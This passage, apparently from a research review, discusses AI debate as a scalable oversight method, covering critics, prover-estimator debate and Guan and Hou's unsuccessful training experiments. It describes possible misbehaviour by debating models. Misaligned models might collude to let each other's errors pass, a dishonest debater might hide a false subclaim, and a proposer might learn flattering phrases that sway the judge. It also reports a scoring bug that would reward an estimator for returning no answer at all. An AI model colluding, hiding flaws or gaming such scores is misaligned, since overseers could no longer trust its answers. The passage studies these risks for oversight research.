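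Both critics were wrong. The first move reaches one end and the second returns to the middle. If h is the average number of further moves needed, then h = ½ × 1 + ½ × (2 + h), which gives h = 3 and a total of 5. The judge was right that the formula fails on this input, but relied on a false figure and evidently did not check it. Choosing critiques by their effect on the judge favours numbers that disagree with the proposer's, whether or not they are correct.

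Arcadia Alignment concludes that an untrained critic was enough on most of its questions, whereas Kenton and colleagues found that a fixed critic did no better than no critic. Both results are tentative, and the second comes from preliminary runs. They may be compatible. Selection happens separately for each question, so the proposer cannot learn a trick that works on the critic everywhere. Training lets the proposer learn such tricks, and they seem to transfer easily. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, rewards from the judge carried over to new problems better than rewards for true answers did, perhaps because one flattering phrase works on many problems while a method of proof suits only some. A critic that learns alongside the proposer can adapt to these tricks.

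All of this assumes that both sides try to win. Two already misaligned models could agree to let each other's errors pass, and the judge would see a one-sided debate or a staged one. Kenton and colleagues rely on starting with models that do not collude.

### Flaws hidden in hard subclaims

Even a critic trained to win may be unable to find the flaw in its opponent's argument. In older forms of debate, a dishonest debater can break a claim into many subclaims and hide the false one so that finding it takes more work than answering the original question. If one of ten subclaims is false and the opponent cannot tell which, it will guess correctly one time in ten.

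Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 to remove that advantage. It works as follows:

1. The prover claims that a particular answer is right.
2. It breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
4. The prover picks the subclaim on which it thinks the estimator is most mistaken.
5. That subclaim becomes the new claim, and the process repeats.
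6. When a claim is simple enough, a trusted checker called the oracle rules on it, and the rewards follow from that ruling.

The estimator can avoid having to locate the flaw by giving all ten subclaims a probability of 90 per cent. If the prover then picks a true one, the estimator's penalty is the squared error, (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01. If the subclaims are independent, these estimates still imply only a 35 per cent chance that all ten are true. However, the estimator could not distinguish this case from one with ten true but hard subclaims. The theory therefore covers only stable arguments, in which small changes in the subclaims' probabilities do not greatly change the probability of the main claim.

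Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play this game on questions about long stories. Most of their work used Llama 3.2 1B, a model with one billion parameters, as both estimator and prover, and two larger commercial models served as the oracle. They trained the estimator to reduce its squared error (the Brier score) and rewarded the prover for exposing the estimator's mistakes and reaching correct answers.

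Neither model improved reliably. The Brier score fluctuated throughout, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate with the three-billion model, the subclaims were barely related to the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator put every probability near 50 per cent even though it could read the story.

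In a comparison without training, the estimator sometimes failed to return a valid probability, and the software recorded a Brier score of zero, the best possible. An estimator that always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25, but if it returned nothing in four cases out of ten, its average would improve to 0.15. Guan and Hou noticed this and discounted the zeros. If a training reward had used them, the estimator would have scored best by never returning a valid probability, whereas the −1 penalty for malformed output discourages this.

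Guan and Hou describe the outcome as a collapse into uninformative or exploitative strategies and attribute it to a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and the way models learn. But the prover hardly changed from its starting point, which fits the simpler explanation that it was trained too little. The one-billion-parameter model trained for at most 100 iterations and its prover was updated only in every fifth, so it received at most 20 updates. The larger models trained for longer, but the eight-billion-parameter model needed four days for just 120 iterations. Guan and Hou also list model size and computing power among the likely causes, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that the failure is structural.

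The theory assumes that the estimator's probabilities are accurate, the subclaims are coherent, the oracle is reliable and both players respond well to each other. A one-billion-parameter model that cannot write coherent subclaims does not meet those conditions, so its failure cannot refute the theory. The failure does show that specifying the right rewards was not enough to make these small models learn the game. The experiments also did not measure whether a prover could hide an error, because the debates were shallow and contained no planted flaws. Guan and Hou suggest training the estimator alone until its probabilities match the outcomes on new subclaims, and only then having it face a prover with an error to hide.
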